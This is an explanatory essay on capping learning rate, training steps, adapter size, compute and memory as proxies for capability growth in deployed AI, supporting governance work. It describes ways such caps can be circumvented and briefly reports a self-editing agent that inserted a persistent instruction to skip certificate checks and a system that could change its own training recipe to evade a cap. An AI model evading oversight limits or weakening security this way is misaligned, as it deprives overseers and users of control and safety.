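# Limits on learning rate, training updates and memory size as stand-ins for AI capability growth

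## How a deployed AI system changes, and which quantities could be capped

A deployed AI system is one that people already use for real work. Many keep changing after release because their operators train them on new data, attach notes and documents to them, or give them more material to work from on each request. Some of these changes are routine, such as learning a product's new name. Others might make the system better at things nobody approved it to do. Several proposals for governing AI would permit the routine changes and forbid the growth in capability, which requires a way to tell the two apart.

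One way to limit how a deployed AI system changes is to cap what goes into the change, such as the number of training updates or the size of the system's memory. This input-side limit applies whatever the result, whereas an outcome-based test measures what the system can do after it has adapted. Input limits appeal mainly because inputs are much easier to count than abilities. But a count may not track the ability that people care about, and judging whether it does takes some knowledge of what physically changes inside a system and around it.

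In a hypothetical example, an internet provider runs a help-desk assistant built on a modest-sized language model. The assistant answers customers, learns from the day's conversations each night, and keeps a growing file of notes.

### Weights and training

A language model takes in text as tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word, and calculates a probability for every token that might come next. Software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation to build up a reply. The model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that determine these probabilities. The help-desk assistant has 8 billion weights.

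Training sets the weights. In pretraining, the long first stage, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text (15 trillion tokens for this one) and compares its probabilities with the tokens that actually came next. The less probability the model gave to the right token, the larger the error. From the error the training software works out a gradient, a list with one slope for each weight, showing how fast the error would rise if that weight rose slightly. A gradient step then moves every weight a short way against its slope:

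new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

Suppose a weight is 0.5000 and its slope is 2. With a learning rate of 0.0001, one step changes the weight to 0.4998. A learning rate ten times higher would change it to 0.4980. Most training software rescales the slopes first, so the real arithmetic is more complicated. Each step uses a batch, a group of examples whose slopes the software averages so that a single odd conversation does not move the weights too far.

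Fine-tuning is the same procedure applied to a model that already works, with far less data. Every night the internet provider fine-tunes its assistant on 2 million tokens of the day's conversations. If each conversation averages 800 tokens, that is 2,500 conversations, which the software processes in batches of 50, taking 50 gradient steps. A second pass over the same conversations would double the steps without adding new text. Steps, examples and tokens are therefore separate counts, and anyone writing a cap has to choose which to limit.

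The provider can change the model without adjusting all 8 billion weights. It can instead train a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of added weights, while the original weights stay frozen. A model's weights sit in large grids, and a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 16 adds to this grid the product of two thin grids, one of 4,096 by 16 and one of 16 by 4,096. The thin grids hold 131,072 numbers in total, under 1% of the full grid. The provider can later detach the adapter to restore the old model. A rule could also cap the adapter's rank or the number of weights being trained.

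### Memory, context and scaffold

Much of what the assistant does depends on text that doesn't change the model's weights. Its context window is the number of tokens it can take in at once, say 128,000. Everything relevant to a reply has to fit there, including the operator's standing instructions, the customer's messages, any manual pages, and the reply so far. Its memory store is the file of notes, kept on an ordinary disk. The scaffold is the set of prompts, tools and code around the model that turns a text predictor into a working system. It looks up the customer's account, selects which notes to fetch, and sends the model's draft to the customer.

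The memory store affects the assistant's output only through the notes loaded into the context window. If the assistant writes 4,000 tokens of notes a day, the file outgrows the window in 32 days. From then on, the scaffold has to search the file and fetch the few notes that seem relevant to each request. The usefulness of a large store therefore depends on how well the scaffold searches it, as well as on its size.

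### What is still there after a restart

If the assistant still differs from the day before after a restart, the difference is a lasting change. Its location shows what kind of change it is.

| What has changed | In the help-desk assistant | What a rule could cap |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Nightly fine-tuning on 2 million tokens | Learning rate, gradient steps, examples, tokens, training compute, number of weights in training |
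| Stored text or code | The notes file, the standing instructions, the scaffold's programs | Size of the store, number of entries, rate of writing |
| Context, with nothing stored | A long manual supplied for one conversation | Length of the window, tokens per request |

The last row covers changes that a restart erases. If a customer pastes in the manual for an unusual router, the assistant is competent with that router until the conversation ends, but not afterwards unless the scaffold saved something. Operators can still make a lasting difference without changing the model's weights, by moving to a longer context window or supplying better documents every time.

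That is easy to overlook if one thinks of a model with fixed weights as a fixed system. *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* uses the engineering distinction between closed-loop systems, whose output feeds back into their later behaviour, and open-loop systems, whose output does not. The essay points out that a system can look open at one level and be closed at another, and gives the example of a language model that keeps its weights fixed but uses memory or context to change its behaviour. The help-desk assistant would be such a system even if the provider cancelled the nightly training.

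Stored text can also pass from one version of a system to the next. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a design in which one AI agent edits both a second agent and its own editing procedure. The experimenters planted tasks that used self-signed security certificates, and the editing agent responded by adding a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks, even after further rounds of editing on clean tasks. Such an instruction might be only a dozen words long, so it would barely count towards a cap on the size of the store.

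Stored text appeals to operators because it is easy to undo. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a framework for running deployed language models, recommends keeping recent facts and user preferences in a memory outside the model, where the operator can correct or delete an item without retraining. Only patterns that prove stable should go into the weights, less often, and with tests to confirm that older abilities survive. This is because repeated fine-tuning can damage skills the model already had. The advice is sensible, but an operator who follows it will do most of the adapting outside the weights, where an input-side limit such as a cap on gradient steps does not apply.

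Deleting a piece of text may not undo its effects once it has shaped other text. Tallam (2026) tested this in *Layered Mutability* with an assistant whose written self-description called for careful, hedged answers. Tallam changed the description to call for brisk, decisive answers, let the assistant build up memories from users who rewarded speed, and then restored the original description but kept the memories. A second model scored how strongly the assistant's replies to five workplace problems showed the brisk style. The score was 2.0 at the start, 7.0 with the new description and the memories, and 5.4 after the restoration, so about two thirds of the shift remained ((5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68).

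The experiment covered five tasks and one family of models, so it is more a demonstration than a measurement. The memories recorded that users wanted speed, and a model that follows its notes would answer briskly under either description, which helps explain the result. Deleting the memories as well would have restored the starting system exactly, because the weights never changed. If the operator had fine-tuned the model on the brisk conversations in the meantime, deleting the memories would not have restored it. The operator would have needed a checkpoint, a saved copy of the earlier weights, and restoring it would have erased everything useful the assistant had learned since.

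Tallam also proposes a rough score for how hard each layer of a system is to govern. It multiplies how often the layer changes, how strongly it affects later behaviour and how hard the changes are to reverse, then divides by how easily people can inspect the layer. An editable self-description scores 0.02, memory 0.61 and weights 0.90. Tallam chose the inputs by hand for illustration, so the scores are not evidence. The ordering is still plausible, because people can read a file of notes but cannot work out what a night of training did by reading 8 billion weights.

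### What a ban on self-improvement has to leave open

These distinctions matter because legislators have started to propose bans. Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would prohibit models that recursively self-improve until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity, according to Stan (2026), *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, which draws on a summary given to CNBC. The nightly fine-tuning makes the help-desk assistant better at its job, using conversations that the assistant helped to write. Few people would want this to count as recursive self-improvement, but the drafters of a ban would have to specify why it doesn't.

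*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) takes a broad view of recursive self-improvement, including systems that revise their own outputs, adapt their scaffolds in use, train on data they generate, or carry out AI research. Pu and colleagues use a narrower definition that would exclude the assistant. They write learning as h = A(B, E), where a learning system A turns experience E into a way of behaving h, guided by built-in preferences B about which lessons to draw. For them, recursive self-improvement means that the system improves B on its own and also revises the procedure that updates B.

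On the help desk, E is the day's conversations and B is, roughly, the training recipe. The nightly run changes h but not the recipe, so the assistant changes without recursively improving itself. It would come closer to the definition if the provider let it choose its own training examples or rewrite the rules for what goes into its notes. Requiring a human to approve each change would not by itself put the system outside the definition, since Pu and colleagues allow for human approval inside the process. The definition is clear enough, but to apply it an inspector would have to know who or what decided on each change to the recipe, which is much harder to establish than the number of gradient steps.

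Definitions that sort systems by their origin are simpler to apply but cover too much. *A Narrow Path*, a plan to prevent the building of superintelligence for at least 20 years, includes a condition that no AI should improve another AI. When a reader called the condition either too unpopular to implement or too weak to be useful, its authors replied that it covers only "found systems", which are produced by mathematical optimisation, and not software that people write by hand. The objection to this was that ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system runs on weights found this way, which seems right. The help-desk assistant is also a found system, and knowing that does not help anyone decide whether tonight's fine-tuning may go ahead.

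Counting inputs avoids some of this trouble, and at least one bill does this. Attorney General Rob Bonta and State Senator Josh Becker introduced it in California on 7 December 2026. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), it would limit the share of computing power that the largest developers devote to AI systems building more capable successors, and a state office would review the limit every quarter. Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving laboratories, so it would not cover the internet provider. Someone would still have to decide which of those laboratories' computing counts as self-improvement and which is ordinary maintenance.

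### Counting the computation

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that go into setting a model's weights. A simple estimate covers most cases:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per weight needed to train on one token. Processing the token takes about 2, one multiplication and one addition. Finding the gradient takes about 4 more, because the software has to trace the error back through the model and also work out the slope for each weight. Tokens count each time the software processes them, so a second pass over the same text adds to the total. With a low-rank adapter, the figure falls to about 4 because the software doesn't need slopes for the frozen weights. The figure is somewhat higher for very long passages, because relating distant tokens to one another takes extra arithmetic that the formula leaves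 out.

For the help-desk assistant, full fine-tuning and one pass over the data give:

- pretraining: 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP
- one night's fine-tuning: 6 × 8 billion × 2 million = 9.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP

Pretraining took 7.5 million times as much computation as one night of fine-tuning, so the provider would need more than 20,000 years of nightly fine-tuning to match it. This ratio does not show whether such small updates can still change what a system is able to do.

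Answering customers also takes computation, but only about 2 FLOP per weight per token, because it doesn't require computing a gradient. A request that fills the 128,000-token window takes around 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, so fewer than fifty such requests use as much computation as the whole night's training. Neither this computation nor the growth of the notes file counts as training compute. The file grows by 4,000 tokens a day, or almost 1.5 million a year, without any gradient steps.

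## What a limit is for, and what makes a quantity a good proxy

Suppose a regulator sets a limit of 100 gradient steps a night for the internet provider's help-desk assistant. This could mean that a larger update is illegal, that it is legal once someone has tested the result, or that nobody will demand a test below 100 steps. How closely the number of steps has to track capability depends on which of these rules the regulator intends.

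### Four jobs for a number

A ban forbids everything over the limit. The draft treaty explained in MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* would do this to large training runs. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants to halt the development of superintelligence until it can be done safely.)

A trigger only requires someone to look more closely. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission and evaluate the model, but it may argue that the presumption is wrong in its case.

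A safe harbour is a level below which the law presumes an activity lawful without a test. The AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that keep learning after release, although it contains no number. Changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as a "substantial modification", which would require a new assessment. A provider might want to document a limit such as "up to 100 steps a night". A proven bound on how far a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour would justify such a limit. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) knew of no technique that provides such a bound and doubted that one would arrive soon.

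A limit can also slow change so that people have time to notice what is happening. Waiting periods between gains in capability have the same purpose. A nightly limit doesn't limit how much the assistant changes in the long run, since at 100 steps a night it could still take 36,500 steps a year.

### Two kinds of mistake

Suppose that many firms make 1,000 nightly updates between them, and that ten of these give a system some dangerous ability. Of the 1,000 updates, 100 exceed a limit on step count, including seven of the dangerous ones. The step count is a loose proxy because the limit misses three dangerous updates and catches 93 others.

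| | Over the limit | Under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless update | 93 (caught by mistake) | 897 |
| Dangerous update | 7 | 3 (missed) |

Used as a ban, this limit blocks 93 useful updates to stop seven bad ones. If exceeding it triggers a test instead, only 100 updates need testing rather than 1,000, and effective tests will still catch the seven bad ones, though 93 firms will get their updates a little late.

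The trigger misses the same three dangerous updates as the ban, so it is better than the ban only if the regulator has another way to catch them. The AI Act provides one by letting the authorities classify a model below the compute threshold as a systemic risk. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in a report for the European Commission's research centre also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, give this as a reason why the threshold does not need to be perfect. A safe harbour removes that option, because the three updates would be presumed lawful. It would also give any firm that wanted to avoid a test a reason to stay under the limit.

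Errors in single cases matter less for limits on pace, because these limits are meant to control total capability growth. If some updates add more capability than their step count suggests and others add less, the differences partly cancel, but not when every firm adopts the same more efficient training method.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue similarly that, for whole models, cruder proxies should trigger less burdensome and less final requirements. They would use training compute only as an initial filter and let capability tests determine most of what a developer then has to do. They also think stricter requirements call for higher thresholds, so a regulator who wanted both a ban and a trigger would need two thresholds, even if both were measured in gradient steps. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) likewise argues that compute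 is popular in legislation because it is an easy, though imperfect, way to pick out models for attention.

### The case for counting inputs

The argument for input-side limits assumes that people can know an input before they make a change, that outsiders can check it, that nobody has to agree on a definition of capability first, and that the input correlates with capability, so limiting the input also limits capability.

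These premises overlap with published criteria for training compute. Heim and Koessler want a metric that tracks risk, is easy to measure, is hard to circumvent, is available before development and deployment, is open to outside verification, and rises with the developer's costs, so that the burden falls on rich companies. Erben and colleagues use a shorter list of four: tracking capability, measurability before deployment, external verifiability and tracking cost. Heim and Koessler also made a first-pass ranking of eleven metrics, including these:

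| Metric | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of circumvention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High |
| Amount and quality of training data | Medium | Medium | Medium to high |
| Architecture and training algorithm | Low | Low | Low to medium |
| Capability evaluations | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium |

Learning rate belongs in the third row, which ranks worst. Heim and Koessler note that a given learning rate may work well with one number of layers and badly with another. The size of a memory store is not among the eleven quantities ranked. However, the ranking compares whole models, so it may not apply to a small update to a deployed system.

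With small updates, the learning rate and number of steps are still known in advance, because the provider's engineers enter them in a settings file, and the software can enforce a limit on both. But advance knowledge is less valuable here. MIRI prefers limits on FLOP to limits on capabilities because people learn a model's abilities only after training it, when it may be too late to contain it. The help-desk provider can train a new version tonight, test it tomorrow and keep the old one running in the meantime. Its problem is the cost of running 365 tests a year. Heim and Koessler think re-evaluating every fine-tuned version would be impractical and suggest doing it periodically. A step count could help decide when the next test is due.

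Outside checking works much less well. Large training runs need buildings full of chips, and cloud companies already keep records of who uses them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software can recognise AI training in cloud data centres with 95% accuracy when the customer isn't trying to hide it. But a single Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, performs up to 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, so at full speed it could finish the assistant's nightly fine-tuning in just over five minutes. At 400 watts, that would use about 0.03 kilowatt-hours, compared with the roughly 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day that Ansari reports for training BLOOM, a large language model. MIRI concedes that even a cluster of 16 newer chips probably can't be monitored reliably.

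That leaves the operator's own logs. Existing laws depend on figures that developers report about themselves, as Ansari points out, but with a giant training run an inspector can at least compare the figure with the size of the data centre. For a small update, the inspector could instead repeat the training. Five minutes of training from yesterday's weights, using the logged conversations and settings, should produce something very close to today's weights, which would expose a false entry. But the operator would have to hand over the model and the customers' conversations, whereas one attraction of compute was that outsiders could verify it without seeing anything confidential. The inspector would also have to check that the logged weights were the ones used to answer customers.

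Justifying a limit of 100 rather than 10 or 10,000 requires a definition of capability, even though counting to 100 does not. People also disagree about what to count. Erben and colleagues warn that each legal definition of training compute encourages developers to design systems that comply with its wording but defeat its purpose. Risk can also change without any additional training input. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that a system can move into a stricter legal category when someone puts it to a new use. For example, if the internet provider started using its assistant to screen job applicants, that change would involve no training steps.

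For small updates, the weakest premise is that the limited quantity correlates with capability. Even for whole models, the connection is indirect. Training compute correlates with a model's error at predicting text, that error with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. If each correlation were 0.8 and the statistical errors at each link were unrelated, compute and risk would have a correlation of only about 0.51 (0.8³).

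The evidence linking compute to capability also comes from pretraining, across models whose compute differs by factors of thousands or millions. One night of fine-tuning uses so little compute compared with pretraining that it would barely count toward a cap on cumulative compute. A cap on only the added compute would need evidence about how such additions affect capability. Heim and Koessler say there is no empirical basis for including fine-tuning in a threshold and recommend leaving it out. But they also cite estimates that improvements made after pretraining can raise capability as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would, although fine-tuning usually takes only about 1% of the compute used in pretraining.

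They reply that such improvements are unlikely to lift a model past others with orders of magnitude more pretraining. That may well be true of general ability, but a regulator might care about one skill, such as breaking into computer networks. Erben and colleagues report that compute predicts average performance over many tasks much better than performance on any single task. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, expects measurements made at training time to become even less reliable once models learn from each user, because one released model could become as many different models as it has users.

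Cost also doesn't separate large operators from small ones here. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run costs about $70 million. At the chip rental price they assume, the help-desk update costs less than a dollar, so a limit low enough to affect it would also affect hobbyists.

### Goodhart's law

Imposing a limit on a proxy may change its correlation with capability. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control, which is now known as Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways this happens in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. In their basic model, a regulator cares about a goal G but can observe only a proxy M, and permits every state in which M is at or above some threshold. A cap instead permits every state in which M is at or below the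 threshold. For the help desk, G is the capability an update adds, and M is the gain expected from its step count.

Regressional Goodhart can occur without anyone behaving badly. If the proxy M equals the gain G plus random error, choosing low values of M selects partly for small gains and partly for errors that make the gain look small. If G and the error both follow a bell curve with the same spread, an update two units below average on M is, on average, only one unit below average in what it adds. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes an imaginary coding assistant that picks up hacking techniques because some of its users are security researchers discussing their work. A short update on those conversations could add more capability than a long one on product names.

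*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest variant to beat, because a regulator who knows the size of the error can correct for it. The distribution of errors also matters. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves that the effect is weak when errors follow a bell curve. When extreme errors are common enough, the proxy and the goal can become negatively correlated among the highest-scoring cases. The same mathematics applies at the low end, so a cap would work poorly if most small updates did almost nothing and a few did a great deal.

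In extremal Goodhart, pressure on a proxy pushes it outside the range where anyone has observed its relationship to the target. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that under-reports wind speeds above those it was designed to measure. A strict cap on pretraining would push developers towards small updates of existing models. The relationship between pretraining compute and capability may not hold for these updates, because fine-tuning that uses few FLOP can bring out abilities that the earlier training had already produced.

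Causal Goodhart arises when a proxy and a goal are correlated but neither causes the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how it could affect a reward model, a program that scores answers during training. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so training with a reward model that favours length will produce longer answers that are no better. For training updates, the common cause might be good data. Operators with a lot of it run more updates and get more capable systems. If a cap made them drop the repetitive half of their data, the number of updates would fall by half, but the capability gain might hardly change.

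In the adversarial variant, someone with other aims manipulates the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant recall the story of British officials in India who paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras to kill. An operator facing a cap on steps can put 500 conversations in each batch instead of 50 and process the same text in a tenth of the steps. Heim and Koessler rate training compute as hard to circumvent because, with a given architecture and training algorithm, using less of it gives a weaker model. But the operator of a small system can change the training recipe overnight, and a system that chooses its own recipe could make the change itself. According to the 2022 reward-model study, its models were too weak for such manipulation to be expected in its experiments, but stronger models call for caution.

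### What people have proposed to cap

A web search found no published proposals to cap learning rate or gradient steps directly. Nearly all the caps that governments and campaigners propose are in FLOP. MIRI's draft has a separate limit for training after pretraining, but it is also in FLOP. At 10²³ FLOP, it would allow the help-desk assistant about a million nights of fine-tuning.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, proposed holding an artificial general intelligence to roughly human limits by capping its working memory, operations per second and storage. They considered more than 10 gigabytes of storage unsafe because a system with that much could keep a copy of Wikipedia. Modern language models fit this scheme badly. At two bytes per weight, the help-desk assistant's 8 billion weights alone take up 16 gigabytes, while its notes file,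 growing by perhaps 16 kilobytes a day, would take some 1,700 years to reach 10 gigabytes. Trazzi and Yampolskiy accept that hardware limits are insufficient by themselves, partly because a system might buy computing power online.

Proposals for systems that learn in use tend to focus on what an update did. *STABLE* (Hoy and Celik, 2025) gives each low-rank adapter update a "stability budget" and checks whether the update stays within it, using a measure such as the drop in correct answers to factual questions. The budget is meant to stop a model from losing what it knew, so an update that added a dangerous skill without causing such a loss could pass. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's "drift bounds" are closer to a cap. They would require a deployed model to stay within some measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, and would trigger a new evaluation if it exceeded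 that distance. The initiative does not say whether to measure the distance in the model's weights or in its answers, and it describes the idea as not yet fully developed.

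## Learning rate and the distance a model moves

The learning rate scales the size of every training step. A low cap on it shortens the individual steps, but doesn't by itself keep a deployed model close to the version that people tested.

### Small steps add up

The difference between a model's weights before and after training is the sum of all the steps in between. This sum can't be longer than the lengths of the steps added together, so:

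distance moved ≤ sum over all steps of (learning rate × size of the update)

The update is the quantity that the training software multiplies by the learning rate. In plain gradient descent, it is the gradient. A cap on the learning rate limits neither the size of the updates nor the number of steps. If the internet provider cuts its assistant's learning rate to a tenth but takes 500 steps a night instead of 50, the upper bound on the distance the model moves stays the same. The model usually moves less than this because some steps undo others, but the cap doesn't cause that.

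In plain gradient descent, a learning-rate cap doesn't limit the size of even a single step. If the provider multiplies the error by ten before computing the gradient, every slope becomes ten times steeper, and a learning rate of 0.00001 moves the weights as far as 0.0001 did before. Many operators clip the gradient, shrinking it whenever its length exceeds a set value. A rule that fixed both the learning rate and the clipping value would limit the size of each step but not the number of steps.

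Most language-model training uses Adam, which divides each weight's average recent slope by the typical size of its recent slopes. Multiplying the error by ten multiplies both figures by ten, so the step stays the same. Each weight moves by roughly the learning rate at every step, however steep its slope. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) gives a maximum step of ten times the learning rate with Adam's usual settings.

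With Adam, then, capping both the learning rate and the number of steps limits how far the weights can move. Suppose the help-desk assistant trains for 50 steps a night at a learning rate of 0.00001. If every step pushes a weight the same way, that weight moves about 0.0005 in a night. For a weight of 0.02, an ordinary size in a language model, that is 2.5%. Over a year of such nights, the same weight could move by 0.18, or nine times its original size.

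This movement is easy to miss when comparing one version with the next. Language models usually run on weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Miahi and Belilovsky trained several models at a learning rate of 0.000003 and found that about 99% of the 16-bit weights were unchanged after any one step, because the changes were too small to show after rounding. The training software keeps a more precise copy of the weights, in which the changes accumulate. A weight of 0.02 has to move by roughly 0.00008 before its 16-bit version changes, which takes about 26 steps in the same direction at that rate.

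### The same training under a different number

The learning rate also depends on how the programmer writes the model down. Suppose the software stores each weight w as a fixed multiplier a times a trained number v, so that w = a × v. The model calculates exactly what it did before, but plain gradient descent now works on v, at a rate r:

- slope for v = a × slope for w
- new v = v − r × a × slope for w
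- new w = a × new v = w − a² × r × slope for w

Training v at rate r is therefore the same as training w at rate a² × r. With a = 10, a declared rate of 0.000001 has the same effect as a rate of 0.0001. For example, if a weight is 0.5 and its slope is 2, the software stores the weight as 0.05 and computes a slope of 20. It lowers the stored number by 0.00002, so the weight falls by 0.0002 to 0.4998, just as it would if trained directly at a rate of 0.0001.

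The steeper slope does not enlarge Adam's steps, so the hidden factor from the multiplier is 10 instead of 100. *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024) gives the correction as the square of the multiplier for plain gradient descent, the multiplier itself for Adam, and none for Adafactor, which sizes its steps in proportion to the weights. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves the results for plain gradient descent and Adam in a more general setting, where each block of weights has its own multiplier and the learning rate can vary during the run.

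*Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) notes that gradient clipping can break exact equivalence, and *A Categorical Atlas* restores it by rescaling the clipping value too. Rounding also causes small differences. An operator who wanted to get under a cap would hardly mind these differences. Operators can also have innocent reasons for using multipliers, because researchers already work with several conventions that put such constants in different places.

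Some models don't need a multiplier that an inspector could find by searching the code. In parts of many networks, a normalising operation rescales the results, so making all the weights in that part ten times smaller doesn't change the output. *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses* (2020) proves that when a whole model has this property, dividing the starting weights and the learning rate by the same number doesn't change the model's outputs during or after training with AdamW, a common version of Adam.

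A regulator might instead cap the percentage by which a step changes the weights. That would work for a multiplier, since w and v change by the same percentage, but it would have problems with adapters.

### Adapters need their own scale

A low-rank adapter adds the product of two thin grids, B and A, to a frozen grid W:

new W = W + (α / rank) × B × A

The operator chooses the constant multiplier α. A starts with random values and B starts at zero, so the first step changes B by an infinite percentage.

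Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) shows that the four settings in this design (α, the size of A's starting values and a learning rate for each grid) give the operator only two independent choices when training with Adam. For example, the operator can divide both learning rates and A's starting values by ten and raise α from 32, a standard value, to 3,200 without changing the training run, as long as they also rescale a tiny constant inside Adam. A cap on an adapter's learning rate would therefore also need limits on α and A's starting values.

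Even without any such adjustment, the same learning rate has different effects on adapters and on full training. The company, which sells fine-tuning tools, tried a range of learning rates on 14 open-weight Llama and Qwen models. The best rate for an adapter was 9.8 times the best rate for training all the weights. Its preliminary evidence suggests a factor nearer 15 for runs of under about 100 steps, such as the help-desk assistant's nightly 50. The company has no adequate theory of why the best rates differ this much. A cap that suited full training would hold adapters to about a tenth of their best rate, and raising it to suit adapters would leave full training almost unrestricted.

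### What small steps do buy

The main benefit of a low learning rate is that it reduces the damage fine-tuning can do to a model's older abilities. Researchers call this damage forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when it is severe. It is a particular problem in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers.

In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a model about the size of the help-desk assistant, on chemistry questions, software tool use and bar-exam questions. After each run they tested nine older abilities, including coding, mathematics and refusing harmful requests. In one comparison of two tool-use runs, the one with the lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 percentage points lower on the new task but 9.27 points higher on the older abilities.

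The trade-off was worse on the bar exam, where the best run gained 23.3 points but lost 9.9 on older abilities. Among runs that lost no more than 2 points, the best gain was only 7.3. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) likewise reports that lowering the learning rate alone reduces forgetting but makes the model learn the new task less well. It proves that the forgetting in one step is at most proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the current error, and so recommends small steps while the error is high and larger ones later.

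*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) compared runs that had reached the same training error at different learning rates, using four models of about a billion weights each. The runs with higher rates had lost more general ability, and their internal representations of text had turned further from the original ones. At each step, this drift grew in proportion to the length of the step, while the improvement on the training data grew more slowly. Ten short steps therefore produce more learning than one long step that causes the same drift.

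A learning-rate cap affects where a model ends up, even if it does not limit how far the model can go. More steps may not fully compensate for a lower rate. When Joshi and colleagues extended training at a low rate from two passes over the data to three, the model still fell short of the gains at higher rates, though they did not test much longer training, such as twenty passes.

Low rates also keep training stable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Miahi and Belilovsky found that this training became unstable at rates above about 0.000005. Operators therefore already have good reasons to stay below such a level, so a cap there would stop very little.

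A lower learning rate might even help a system grow more capable. Joshi and colleagues trained one model on chemistry and then on tool use. At a higher rate, it reached 64% on tool use but lost much of its chemistry, whereas at a lower rate it learned tool use and kept its chemistry. A help-desk assistant that trains every night would benefit in the same way, because forgetting less each time could let it accumulate more skills over a year.

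### Counting the weights that change

A regulator could limit how many weights the operator may train instead of limiting the learning rate. An ordinary adapter trains millions of numbers even at rank 1. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) introduces TinyLoRA, an adapter that can train as few as one number. For each grid of weights in the model, TinyLoRA finds the two directions in which the grid stretches its input most. Fixed random grids specify ways of mixing these directions, and the trained numbers determine how much of each mixture to add. Many of the model's grids share the same few trained numbers.

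One experiment used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a collection of 7,500 school-level maths problems, with four attempts at each problem and three passes over the set. The model's score on separate test problems rose from 76% to 91% with only 13 trained numbers, which take up 26 bytes, and to 95% with 120. Supervised fine-tuning did much worse, reaching 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120.

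In a second experiment, Morris and colleagues took the untrained model's GSM8K score, 88.2%, from earlier work. Training 13 numbers added less than four points to that score, so part of the first gain may come from learning to present answers as the scoring program expects. The gains were larger on the harder tests in the second experiment. With more difficult training problems, training 13 numbers raised the average over six maths tests from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion weights, which raised it to 55.2%.

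The results cover only mathematics, and they depend on the model. Llama models barely improved with fewer than five trained numbers, and the Qwen models' pretraining data may have included similar problems. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and mainly learned a style, such as writing longer solutions. That would help explain how a 26-byte update could be enough, but the cap would still fail to limit capability, because the model solves more problems after the update than before it. They also found that larger models need fewer trained numbers to get most of the benefit, so any fixed limit would become looser as models grew.

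A limit on adapter rank is more promising for supervised fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab found that low-rank adapters learn as fast as full training at first and then fall behind, apparently because they run out of capacity. It cites an estimate that a network can store about 2 bits per weight. A rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-weight Llama model has about 3 million weights, so it could hold about 6 million bits. Text usually carries around 1 bit per token that the model could not have predicted. At that rate, the help-desk assistant's 2 million tokens a night would fill a rank-1 adapter in three nights.

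Reinforcement learning needs far less adapter capacity. The company estimates that the usual methods extract at most about one bit from each attempt, roughly whether it succeeded. Training on 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each therefore supplies at most about 320,000 bits, about a tenth of the number of weights in the adapter. In the company's experiments on maths problems, training rank-1 adapters worked as well as full training. The operator can also avoid the limit by adding a finished adapter to the main weights and starting a new one. Doing this daily with rank-1 adapters could produce a change of rank 365 after a year.

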